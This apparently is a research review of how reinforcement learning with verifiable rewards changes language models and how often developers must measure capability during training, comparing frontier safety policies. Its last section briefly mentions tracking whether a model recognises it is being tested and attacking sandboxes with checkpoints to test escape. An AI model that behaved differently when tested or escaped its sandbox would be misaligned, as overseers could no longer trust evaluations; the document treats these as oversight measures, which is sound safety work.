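| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

Steering vectors produced at least 80% of the gain from full training in all four models, including both Llama models. But two of the models scored near zero before training, so much of their gain probably came from correcting the format of their answers. Full training may also have been poorly tuned, since it did worse than both adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B and the team tried few settings.

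Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, then trained a single vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model, averaged over six tests. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the untrained model's average by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and closed only a modest part of the gap.

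### Bits per response

Small adapters may be enough because the rewards contain so little information. If a response passes with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

A pass/fail reward carries 1 bit of information when half of the responses pass, 0.34 bits at the wind problem's starting pass rate of 6.3%, and 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 99%. A random reward can also carry 1 bit, but it gives no information about whether the response is correct.

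Thinking Machines showed that the same limit applies to the training update. Each response contributes $A_i s_i$ to the update, its advantage times the direction in weight space that makes the response more probable. The direction depends on the model and the text but not on the checker, so all the information from the checker comes through the advantage. Their MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each. At one bit per response, that gives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store this information.

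Even this total can be far too high, because it counts every verdict as new information. In the one-problem run, the label determines every verdict. The untrained model already gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its answers, so picking that answer out from the others takes only

$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.063} \approx 4 \text{ bits}$$

The first 60 steps used 61,440 responses and raised the MATH500 score by 33.8 points, but the rewards supplied only about 4 bits of information on which answer was right. The rest of the improvement had to come from the model or from the training process.

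With TinyLoRA, the adapter's size sets a second limit on how much training can add. Its 13 bf16 parameters take up 208 bits, which have to hold everything that training adds from the rewards, the text or chance. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the mathematical ability must already be in the base model, and training mostly selects a way of using it. This fits the pass@k evidence that ordinary RLVR mainly increases how often a model produces solutions it could already reach.

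### What the argument leaves open

A model can work out things during training that the reward information does not contain. Chess programs have reached superhuman strength from the rules, which fit on a page, and the results of games against themselves. If training can change every weight, the model has room to store such discoveries. A 26-byte adapter has very little room, so it makes a much stronger case for latent ability than a long run of full training, such as that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from about 5.3 million responses.

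The sampled text also shapes the update, since it determines the direction $s_i$. The model generates this text, so it adds no outside facts, but it affects which behaviours training strengthens. Kulkarni and colleagues removed this influence by replacing GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to predict promising settings. They scored each candidate adapter only by how many of 256 problems the model solved. Each score carries at most about 8 bits, and a typical run tried around 400 candidates, so the total is at most about 3,200 bits.

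With one, two and four trained parameters, this search raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's MATH500 score by 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points, while GRPO raised it by 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9. Pass counts are evidently enough to train adapters this small. With 64 and 256 parameters, the search did worse than GRPO on average, so the detail in the gradients becomes more useful as the adapter grows.

The training procedure supplies information too. Researchers choose the prompt, the answer format and the learning rate, and choosing the best of seven learning rates adds at most 2.8 bits. TinyLoRA also builds its update from the strongest directions in the pretrained weights, which reflect what the model learned in pretraining. The 26 bytes work only in combination with those weights and the fixed random matrices.

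Finally, a few bits can change behaviour a great deal. Choosing one token from Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 takes roughly 17 bits, and the choice of "To" was worth 10 points or more. What a small number of bits does limit is overfitting. Zhu, Alur and Kang proved that, with probability $1-\delta$, accuracy on new problems of the same kind falls below accuracy on the training problems by at most about

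$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the compressed size of the adapter in bits and $m$ is the number of training problems. This simplified form assumes many sampled responses per problem. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, it gives about 10 points. The adapter can't have memorised thousands of answers, but the formula puts no ceiling on the gain. It also requires training problems that are independent of the base model, which contamination would violate.

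### Where small adapters fall short

A tiny adapter may be able to store a good solution that reinforcement learning fails to find. To get around this, Zhu, Alur and Kang trained a teacher with a rank-64 LoRA, then distilled it into a TinyLoRA student and rounded each of the student's parameters to one of five values. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. When the team trained the small adapter directly, the accuracy they could guarantee was 15% lower on average. A small final adapter that works well may therefore have needed a larger one during training.

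Larger adapters are also needed when the training data contains a lot to learn. In Thinking Machines' SFT experiments, low-rank LoRA learned more slowly than full training once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. The adapter's placement matters too, since LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of parameters.

Cutting the number of trained parameters reduces computation by a much smaller proportion. The model still has to generate every response, and GRPO still has to pass gradients back through the frozen layers. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds as much computation per pass as full training. Kulkarni's gradient-free search used about 30% of GRPO's training computation, but its advantage over GRPO began to shrink at eight parameters.

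## How the gain arrives over the course of a run

Training on the wind problem brought most of its gain within 60 steps, while training on problem 13 was still raising scores after step 500. Whether a developer could have predicted either curve from the first checkpoints depends on how steadily a model changes. Two studies from 2026 found that the weights change very steadily during RLVR, but benchmark scores often do not, even in the same run.

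### Straight lines in the weights

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's value across the saved checkpoints of a run. (They are not the team that trained on a single problem.) They measured the fit by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distances from the line}}{\text{squared distances from the average}}$$

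which is 1 if every checkpoint lies on the line and 0 if the line does no better than the weight's average value. They also followed the outputs. The starting model wrote a fixed set of answers to AIME 2024 problems, and the team tracked the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token in them.

| Model | Training | Median R², weights | Weights with R² above 0.7 (%) | Median R², tokens |
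|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 0.85 | 79 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GRPO | 0.77 | 74 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 0.87 | 82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO, instruction following | 0.81 | 78 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 0.75 | 70 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 0.43 | 26 | 0.34 |

Across twelve reinforcement-learning runs, the median for weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made little difference. Tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while the probabilities of tokens in routine calculations hardly changed.

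An R² of 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds, because even a weight that drifts at random has an average R² of about 0.44. Random walks tend to end some distance from where they began. The SFT run is close to that level and the reinforcement-learning runs are well above it, but the SFT run is a poor comparison because it used a different dataset and a learning rate a thousand times higher than most of the others. The fits also leave out weights that never changed, which can be more than half of the model.

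Single updates are far noisier than these lines suggest. The team reports that individual gradients have a correlation of less than 0.03 with the overall direction of the run. But random movements largely cancel out, so even if only 3% of each update were a component in a shared direction, those components would add up to more than the noise after about $(1/0.03)^2 \approx 1{,}100$ updates.

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the noise causes the straight lines, because only the most common patterns in successful answers remain after averaging. When they randomly flipped the sign of the training signal for some tokens in SFT, the median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58. This supports a role for noise, but 0.58 is still lower than the R² of every reinforcement-learning run.

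They also prove that, while the weights stay close to their starting values, the GRPO update stays close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v_R$$

where $p$ is the current success rate and $v_R$ is the average direction that would make the starting model's correct responses more probable. The direction is fixed from the beginning, and the factor in front only changes from 0.5 to 2 as $p$ goes from 20% to 80%. However, a model that never solves a task at first has no correct responses to average, so the theorem is of little use for new abilities.

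### Predicting later checkpoints

If the weights follow straight lines during training, extending those lines should give a later checkpoint without training it. Wang, Liu and colleagues drew a line through the weights of the DeepScaleR model at steps 0 and 300 and extended it. The computed model's AIME 2024 score peaked when they extended the line to about step 900 and fell when they extended it further.

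Alternating 20 real steps with 100 computed ones worked better. The model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach that level. The saving was smaller at higher scores. Reaching 40% took 900 real steps on a different schedule, which reduced training by a factor of only 1.6.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, used every checkpoint from the start of a run instead of just two. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of the change so far. They then fitted a line to the distance travelled in that direction and extended it to step $T$:

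$$\hat{W}_T = W_0 + (aT + b)\,v_1$$

The fit had an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. This is much higher than for single weights, partly because the distance combines the movements of millions of weights, which cancels out much of their individual noise.

The team trained three Qwen base models with GRPO on the MATH dataset for 500 steps. The table gives the MATH test scores of the checkpoints they evaluated.

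| Model | Untrained (%) | Real step 500 (%) | Steps observed | Computed step 200 (%) | Step 500 (%) | Step 750 (%) | Step 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 50 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| | | | 75 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
| | | | 125 | 69.1 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 50 | 81.7 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| | | | 75 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
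| | | | 125 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 50 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| | | | 75 | 85.9 | 87.0 | 78.3 | 50.4 |
| | | | 125 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

Every computed checkpoint for step 500 came within 4 points of the real one, but most of the gain had already happened by the end of the observed window. With 75 observed steps, the checkpoints computed for step 100 had 84%, 73% and 67% of the three models' full gains. The method therefore predicted the slow last part of each curve. Assuming no improvement after step 100 would have been wrong by 4 to 6 points.

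Longer predictions were unreliable. The paper's abstract describes continued improvement when 50 observed steps are extended to step 1,000, but all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500. Qwen3-8B-Base fell to 22.7%, far below its score before training. Observing more steps helped that model but harmed Qwen3-4B-Base, so a developer can't know in advance how many steps to observe. The real runs stopped at step 500, so the later predictions can't be compared with real checkpoints. Continued training might have avoided such a fall because, unlike extrapolation, it adjusts its updates when rewards drop.

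### Steady change and steep scores

The computed checkpoints also show that a straight path in the weights reveals little about the score. They lie on an exact line, and each step moves the weights by the same amount. Yet the version of Qwen3-8B-Base computed from 50 steps scored 84.6% at step 100 and 84.7% at step 500, then lost 27 points over the next 250 steps.

Accuracy can rise steeply for a similar reason. Suppose training raises the log-odds of solving a problem by 0.1 per step. Going from 10% to 90% takes

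$$\frac{1}{0.1}\left(\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right) \approx 44 \text{ steps}$$

Going from 0.1% to 1% takes 23 steps at the same rate, but on a chart of accuracy that progress is invisible.

The score on a task that needs several successes in a row rises later and more steeply. The next table shows a hypothetical task whose parts each start at 10%, improve at this rate and succeed independently of one another.

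| Step | One part (%) | Five parts (%) | Ten parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |
| 20 | 45.1 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 85.8 | 46.6 | 21.7 |
| 60 | 97.8 | 89.6 | 80.2 |
| 80 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 97.0 |

The climb from 10% to 90% takes 44 steps for a one-part task, 33 for five parts and 32 for ten. Adding parts makes the climb somewhat steeper but mainly delays it. Someone who tested the ten-part task at steps 0 and 20 would see no progress, although by step 20 the model had become more than four times as reliable at each part.

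*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) found that accuracy on real multi-step tasks falls roughly as $p^x$, where $p$ is the accuracy on one step and $x$ is the number of steps. It also calls the appearance of new abilities a sharp phase transition, because models reached about 60% accuracy on average by the end of training on tasks they could not solve before. That final accuracy does not show how quickly the models improved during training.

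A constant rate of 0.1 is probably too generous for rare successes. As Bay and Yearick's identity shows, the GRPO update from a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, which for large groups is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step when $p$ is one half, and by

$$0.2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

in general. Going from 0.1% to 10% then takes about 289 steps, and going from 10% to 90% takes only 53. Small groups would make the first part longer still, because most of them would contain no success. Adam would shorten it, since it partly evens out the size of updates. Even so, an ordinary training rule can produce a long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise, with no sudden event inside the model.

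### Tasks that stay flat and then jump

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for such jumps in tasks that a model could not solve at all. They turned Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts only robots carrying a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

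With no successes in 12,800 attempts, the average success rate could still be as high as about 0.02%. At that rate, training on 768 responses per step would produce a correct program about once every six steps. But rewarding only fully correct programs did not improve the model, so the team first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This partial score stopped improving after about 100 steps, when almost no programs were fully correct.

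After the reward was switched to full solutions only, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The model can improve a great deal during the flat stretch. A rise in its success rate from 0.01% to 1% covers half the distance in log-odds from 0.01% to 50%, and increases the number of rewarded programs from one every 13 steps to nearly eight per step. A chart of accuracy would still look flat during such a rise, though the paper does not establish that the success rate rose this way.

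Other runs followed the same pattern. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia also learned the puzzle family after a long delay. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on programs that simulate bouncing balls, its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to about 70%. This run used no partial rewards, because the model could already solve a few of the problems.

Sun and colleagues call these jumps grokking. Strictly, that term describes runs in which only generalisation comes late, but here the training score itself stayed flat at first. The jumps also differ from the early gains of Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH500. Those models scored at least 36% at the start, so their improvement did not depend on first finding a correct answer.

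### Gaps in difficulty

Most training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a model may learn the easy ones first and use what it learned on the rest. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed this mathematically for a one-layer transformer that has to carry out $L$ operations in the correct order. It already knows each operation and has to learn which one comes next. If $\Delta$ is its margin for choosing the right operation, success and the main part of the gradient are approximately

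$$\text{success} \approx \Delta^L, \qquad \text{gradient} \propto \Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The gradient from a 5-step problem is about 800 times as large as the gradient from a 35-step problem at a margin of 0.8, but less than twice as large at 0.98. Long problems therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient until the model is very reliable on short ones.

Further progress depends on the gaps between problem lengths. With small gaps, the next length starts to produce useful rewards while the model is still learning the previous one, so progress is continuous. With large gaps, the model has almost finished learning the short problems before the long ones produce a useful signal, and the remaining gradient is tiny. The theory then predicts a long plateau followed by a much faster rise.

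In the team's small artificial experiments, performance improved fairly smoothly when the model trained on problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45. When it trained on lengths 5 and 35, performance on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout, which confirmed the plateau but not the jump.

Huang and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to multiply numbers, for 1,000 updates each. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct either on every length from three to nine digits or on only three, six and nine digits. The model improved steadily when the lengths were closely spaced. With wider gaps, it made no progress on the longer multiplications for long periods, then improved suddenly on some and still not on others. The same model and algorithm can therefore produce smooth or abrupt gains, depending on the mix of problems.

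### Measurements at closely spaced steps

Few studies measure a model often enough to tell a sudden jump from a fast but gradual climb. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 problems for ten consecutive steps, with eight responses per problem at each step. It counted the problems that went from no correct response to at least one.

Chance alone produces many of these changes. A problem with a constant success rate of 5% has no correct response among eight with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. The probability that it looks unsolved at one step and solved at the next is

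$$0.66 \times 0.34 \approx 0.22$$

even if the model has learned nothing. To study the role of chance, the researchers returned to the step with the most newly solved problems and repeated the training from there, changing only the random sampling.

The clearest case of a jump within a single update comes from supervised training. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a 360-million-parameter model's preference for particular next words after each of 50 updates. For the word "longing", the underlying scores moved slowly, but one update changed the preference measure by 33.7 times the average, which was about two-thirds of all the movement. Other words changed less abruptly. This does not show that benchmark scores jump as sharply, because an average over hundreds of problems usually can't flip in one update the way a preference between two words can.

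Slow gains are also common. The DeepScaleR checkpoints that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested scored 31.7% on AIME 2024 at step 200, 33.9% at step 400, 34.9% at step 800 and 38.3% at step 1,200. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints, and its score on grade-school word problems rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. Such a small gain leaves little room for a jump, so this run is weak evidence about whether larger gains arrive smoothly.

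A model's writing can change suddenly without a sudden gain in ability. Some accounts of reinforcement learning describe "aha moments", when a model stops in the middle of an answer and reconsiders. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined more than a million answers, with 10 to 20 checkpoints per run, and found such changes of course in about 6% of them. These changes generally did not make the answers more accurate at any stage of training.

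### Differences between runs and reversals

The timing of a jump can vary widely between runs with identical settings. Suppose the rise begins when the model happens to find a working strategy, with the same small chance at every step. If the average wait is 450 steps, one run in ten will start to rise within 47 steps, and one in ten will wait more than 1,036. The spread would be narrower if the rise depended on many small improvements instead of one discovery. The published settings for Sun's experiments list a single random seed, so the 450-step figure comes from one run and may not be typical.

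Chance can also determine whether a gain happens at all, as it did in Mao and colleagues' random-reward runs from a single OLMo-2 checkpoint.

A high score can be temporary. In one of Sun's runs on another family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model learned the task after a long plateau, then collapsed when training continued. Chen and colleagues trained the distilled Llama model on random rewards without clipping, and it also collapsed, soon after its best score.

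Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the weights stopped following straight lines near the point where policy entropy collapsed. This loss of linearity may be a warning sign or a consequence of the collapse, since it is unclear which came first. A straight path also does not guarantee a successful run. At ten times the usual learning rate, the median R² was still 0.84, but the AIME 2024 score was about 32% instead of 42%.

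### When early checkpoints predict later ones

Early checkpoints are most useful for predicting later ones when the model already solves a fair share of the problems, the training data stays the same and the prediction does not reach far ahead. The three models in Wei's study met these conditions up to step 500. All started with MATH scores of at least 48%, so correct answers contributed to the updates from the first step. Wang, Liu and colleagues expect that a change in the mix of training problems would bend the path into a series of straight segments. A prediction made before such a change would then extend the path in the wrong direction.

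When a model starts near zero on a task, neither a flat score nor partial credit reliably shows whether it will learn the task. The share of test cases passed rose and then stalled both in the puzzle family that Qwen3-4B-Instruct eventually mastered and in a harder family where it never produced a fully correct program. The more useful difference was that a few complete solutions appeared in the first family, though too rarely to notice on an ordinary chart.

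Training first on related tasks can also change the outcome in ways that do not show in early scores. Sun and colleagues compared two families of preparatory puzzles of similar difficulty. The model almost completely mastered the target puzzles after training on the family that, like the target, involved matching patterns, but its success rate remained low after training on the other family, which involved comparing numbers.

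*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that models did not learn to solve some problems reliably, even though they sometimes answered them correctly at the start of training. The reasoning behind the correct answers was often poor and did not improve during training, so rewarding those answers reinforced shortcuts that did not generalise.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that tests of intermediate checkpoints give only limited assurance about a final model if a little more training can produce a new capability. The evidence from RLVR supports this most strongly for tasks that have many dependent steps and that the model very rarely solves at first. On such tasks, a model that scores low twice in a row may be learning nothing or may be about to improve rapidly, and the scores alone can't show which.

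## How often capability has to be measured during a run

A developer who tests a model during training wants to notice a large capability gain before it goes too far. How often they need to test depends on the largest rise they are willing to miss between two tests and how fast the model's capability could plausibly rise.

### The interval rule

If a score can rise by at most $r$ points per training step, it can rise by at most $r\Delta$ points in $\Delta$ steps. To keep any unseen rise within a tolerance of $\tau$ points, the measurement interval has to satisfy

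$$\Delta \le \frac{\tau}{r}$$

The run on problem 11 gained 28 points on MATH500 in its first 20 steps, an average of 1.4 points per step. With a tolerance of 5 points, the rule gives an interval of $5/1.4 \approx 3.6$ steps, so the developer has to test at least every three steps. Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints only every 20 steps.

Even testing every three steps may be too infrequent. The rate of 1.4 points per step is an average over a stretch in which nobody tested the model, so the peak rate must have been at least that high. If the 28 points came within five steps, the rate was 5.6 points per step, and even a test after every step could miss a gain of more than 5 points. Leaving noise aside, saved checkpoints always give a lower limit on $r$, and so an upper limit on the interval between tests.

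The rule also assumes that training pauses until the test result is known. If training continues for $L$ more steps while the test runs, $\Delta + L$ must stay below $\tau/r$.

One interval rarely suits a whole run. The wind-problem run gained 0.89 points per step up to step 20, 0.40 per step from there to step 60, and less than 5 points in total over the remaining 1,800 steps. Testing every 5 steps to step 20, every 12 to step 60, and once at the end would have been enough. That is about nine tests, compared with 667 for testing every three steps to step 2,000. But the developer could not have known this schedule in advance, and testing mostly at the start would miss a late rise like the one on the robot-sorting puzzles. If the log-odds of success rise by $k$ per step, accuracy climbs fastest at 50%, where it gains $k/4$ per step. For $k = 0.1$ that is 2.5 points per step, so testing every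 two steps is frequent enough whenever the climb comes.

### Noise

A test has to be precise enough to detect a 5-point rise. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of one score is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ for $n$ problems with one answer each. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The table lists two standard errors of this difference as the smallest detectable rise, along with the number of steps the model would need to gain that much at 1.4 points per step.

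| Problems | Standard error of one score (points) | Standard error of a difference (points) | Smallest clear rise (points) | Steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 18.4 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Limiting the gain between tests to 5 points requires a test every 3.6 steps, but with 500 problems per test, two consecutive tests can't reliably detect a rise that small. A test using one year's AIME problems would show almost nothing until the full 28-point gain had occurred.

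Using the same problems in every test makes changes in the score easier to detect, because problems that the model gets right both times or wrong both times don't affect the difference. If 10% of the 500 answers change between two tests, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.2 points to about 1.4. Detecting a 5-point rise with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, then takes about 310 problems instead of 1,570. Sampling several answers per problem also reduces the error. With 32 answers to each of 30 problems, the sampling error of one score is at most 1.6 points, although the result then applies only to those 30 problems.

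Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a rise that did not happen, a hundred independent comparisons have a 92% chance of showing at least one. A developer can require a second test before acting on an alarm, but that takes up some of the time between scheduled tests.

### The cost of a test

Simple benchmarks take little compute to run. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so one of Wang's steps, with 1,024 responses, takes $1{,}024 \times 8 = 8{,}192$ units, where a unit is one operation per parameter for every token in a response. Answering 500 questions once takes 1,000 units if the answers are equally long, so a test every three steps adds about 4% to the compute of the run. Measuring pass@64 on the same questions requires 32,000 answers, which take as much compute as nearly eight training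 steps. Doing that every three steps would use 2.6 times as much compute as the training.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can't be repeated this often, because they take preparation by specialists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reports that when the company had to assess its models every three months, teams put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also reports that the latest round under that rule finished three days late, because the teams were still improving how they drew out the model's abilities. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or taking the best of several answers. Either omission can hide an ability that a little training would reveal, so it may be better to finish a test late than to rush it.

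Saving a model takes far fewer resources than testing it. Miahi and Belilovsky needed to send only 108 MB per update for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a developer could store the changes from every step and test only some of the checkpoints. If a later test showed a large rise, repeated halving could trace it to one step out of a thousand with ten more tests, provided that the score rose only once and the tests were precise enough. This would identify the checkpoint to return to, but it would not provide a timely warning.

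### Other signs that a test is due

Many of these tests would be unnecessary if some cheaper quantity showed when a model's abilities were likely to have changed.

Companies first used training compute to decide when to test. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's original framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as additional compute. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred the twofold threshold. It noted that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so a threefold increase or less might also change the risks.

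Both multiples are far too coarse for reinforcement learning. The 28-point gain took about 1/230,000 of the compute used to pretrain the model, so a developer could repeat those 20 steps more than 200,000 times before total compute doubled. Anthropic did cover post-training in its six-month clause, but measured it in months.

A developer could instead count only the compute of the current reinforcement-learning run and test each time it doubles. Reaching step 2,048 would take 12 tests, most of them early, when many of the known gains occurred. The drawback is the long gaps between later tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct began to master the robot-sorting puzzles about 450 steps after the switch to full-solution rewards. Tests 256 and 512 steps after the switch would have come before and after that point.

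The amount of training data is no better as a trigger for measuring capability. A run on a single problem uses all its data in the first step, so a rule based on new examples would never trigger another test.

Scheduling capability measurements by calendar time doesn't work because a run can be so short. In Spurious Rewards, 300 steps took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, and all five rewards produced a substantial gain within 50 steps, or about four hours. About 180 such runs could be completed one after another in six months.

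The amount of weight change isn't a reliable trigger for measuring capability either, since Mao and colleagues moved the weights just as far without a large gain as with one. A gain can also come from training an adapter of only 26 bytes.

Divergence from the last tested checkpoint is a better candidate, because it measures what the model writes. It even comes with a guarantee. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two checkpoints' complete responses, averaged over the test prompts, then a result known as Pinsker's inequality limits the change in pass@1:

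$$|\text{change in score}| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

To guarantee a change of no more than 5 points, $D$ has to stay below $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ per response. For a 500-token answer, that is an average of 0.00001 per token.

A looser threshold gives no such guarantee. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start its answers with "To" raised its score by 10 points or more. If the model originally did so a tenth of the time and then learned to do it always, the divergence would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ per response, or about 0.005 per token. This is hundreds of times the guaranteed limit, yet small enough to look unimportant on a chart of average divergence. Large divergence can also be harmless. In the wind-problem run, the model's training answers turned into multilingual nonsense while its answers to test problems stayed readable. Divergence measured only on the training prompts may therefore not show how much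 the model's answers to other problems have changed.

Tracking the training reward requires no extra tests, and on the trained task it can be more sensitive than a test. A logarithmic plot of rare correct answers, counted over hundreds of steps, could show an increase long before a chart of accuracy does. But the reward doesn't measure performance on other tasks, and gains often spread, as they did from graph puzzles to MATH500. When rewards are random, the reward curve is flat by design, even if the test score rises by 20 points.

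### Rules in force

Current rules mostly schedule measurement by months, releases or completed runs. Anthropic's policy no longer uses a compute multiple. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months, and each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of an individual model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

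The 30-day limit starts only once Anthropic has made that determination, so it governs how quickly the company must report a change. The interval rule concerns how soon anyone notices the change. Even the older, more definite schedule caused disagreement. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one participant objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and another replied that this amounted to the six-month commitment the critic wanted.

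Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the interval rule. After a post-training run is complete, Google checks various checkpoints for a material change in capability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. If the change could undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable, Google must do a full assessment before releasing the new version externally.

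Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. They are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In the notation used here, an alert threshold has to lie at least

$$r \times \Delta$$

below the critical level. If the developer tests only at the end of each run, $\Delta$ is the length of the run, and the margin has to exceed the largest gain that one run can produce. For the wind problem that would be 38 points. Google allows for both ways of restoring a margin that has become too small, since it may test more often or change the thresholds. It does not give a number for either.

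OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a system that reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A system that reaches the Critical level needs them during development as well. A developer can meet this requirement on time only if it notices during development that the model has reached the Critical level, so how often it measures capability matters more here than for a rule about release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework and applying tougher safeguards as it scaled up post-training. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

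The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks companies to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. Each company sets its own trigger points, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI applies the EU rules by reviewing at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if post-training changes what the model can do. That requirement would cover a gain from a very short run if someone measured it.

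Companies accept in principle that models should be tested during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment as typical. How far apart the tests during training may be is still an open question.

### What developers test during training

OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning on September 29, 2026, as part of its work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under the guidelines, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, set levels that block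 further progress, and use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes that contain the models. The outline in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* adds separate alignment tests, worst-case stress tests, and the ability to pause a run or roll it back.

These measures are mainly about how a model behaves and whether it can escape. Capability tests measure something different, but once someone has saved and loaded a checkpoint for an attack on a sandbox, they could also run a short benchmark on it with little extra work. The ability to roll back would also make more frequent checkpoints more useful.

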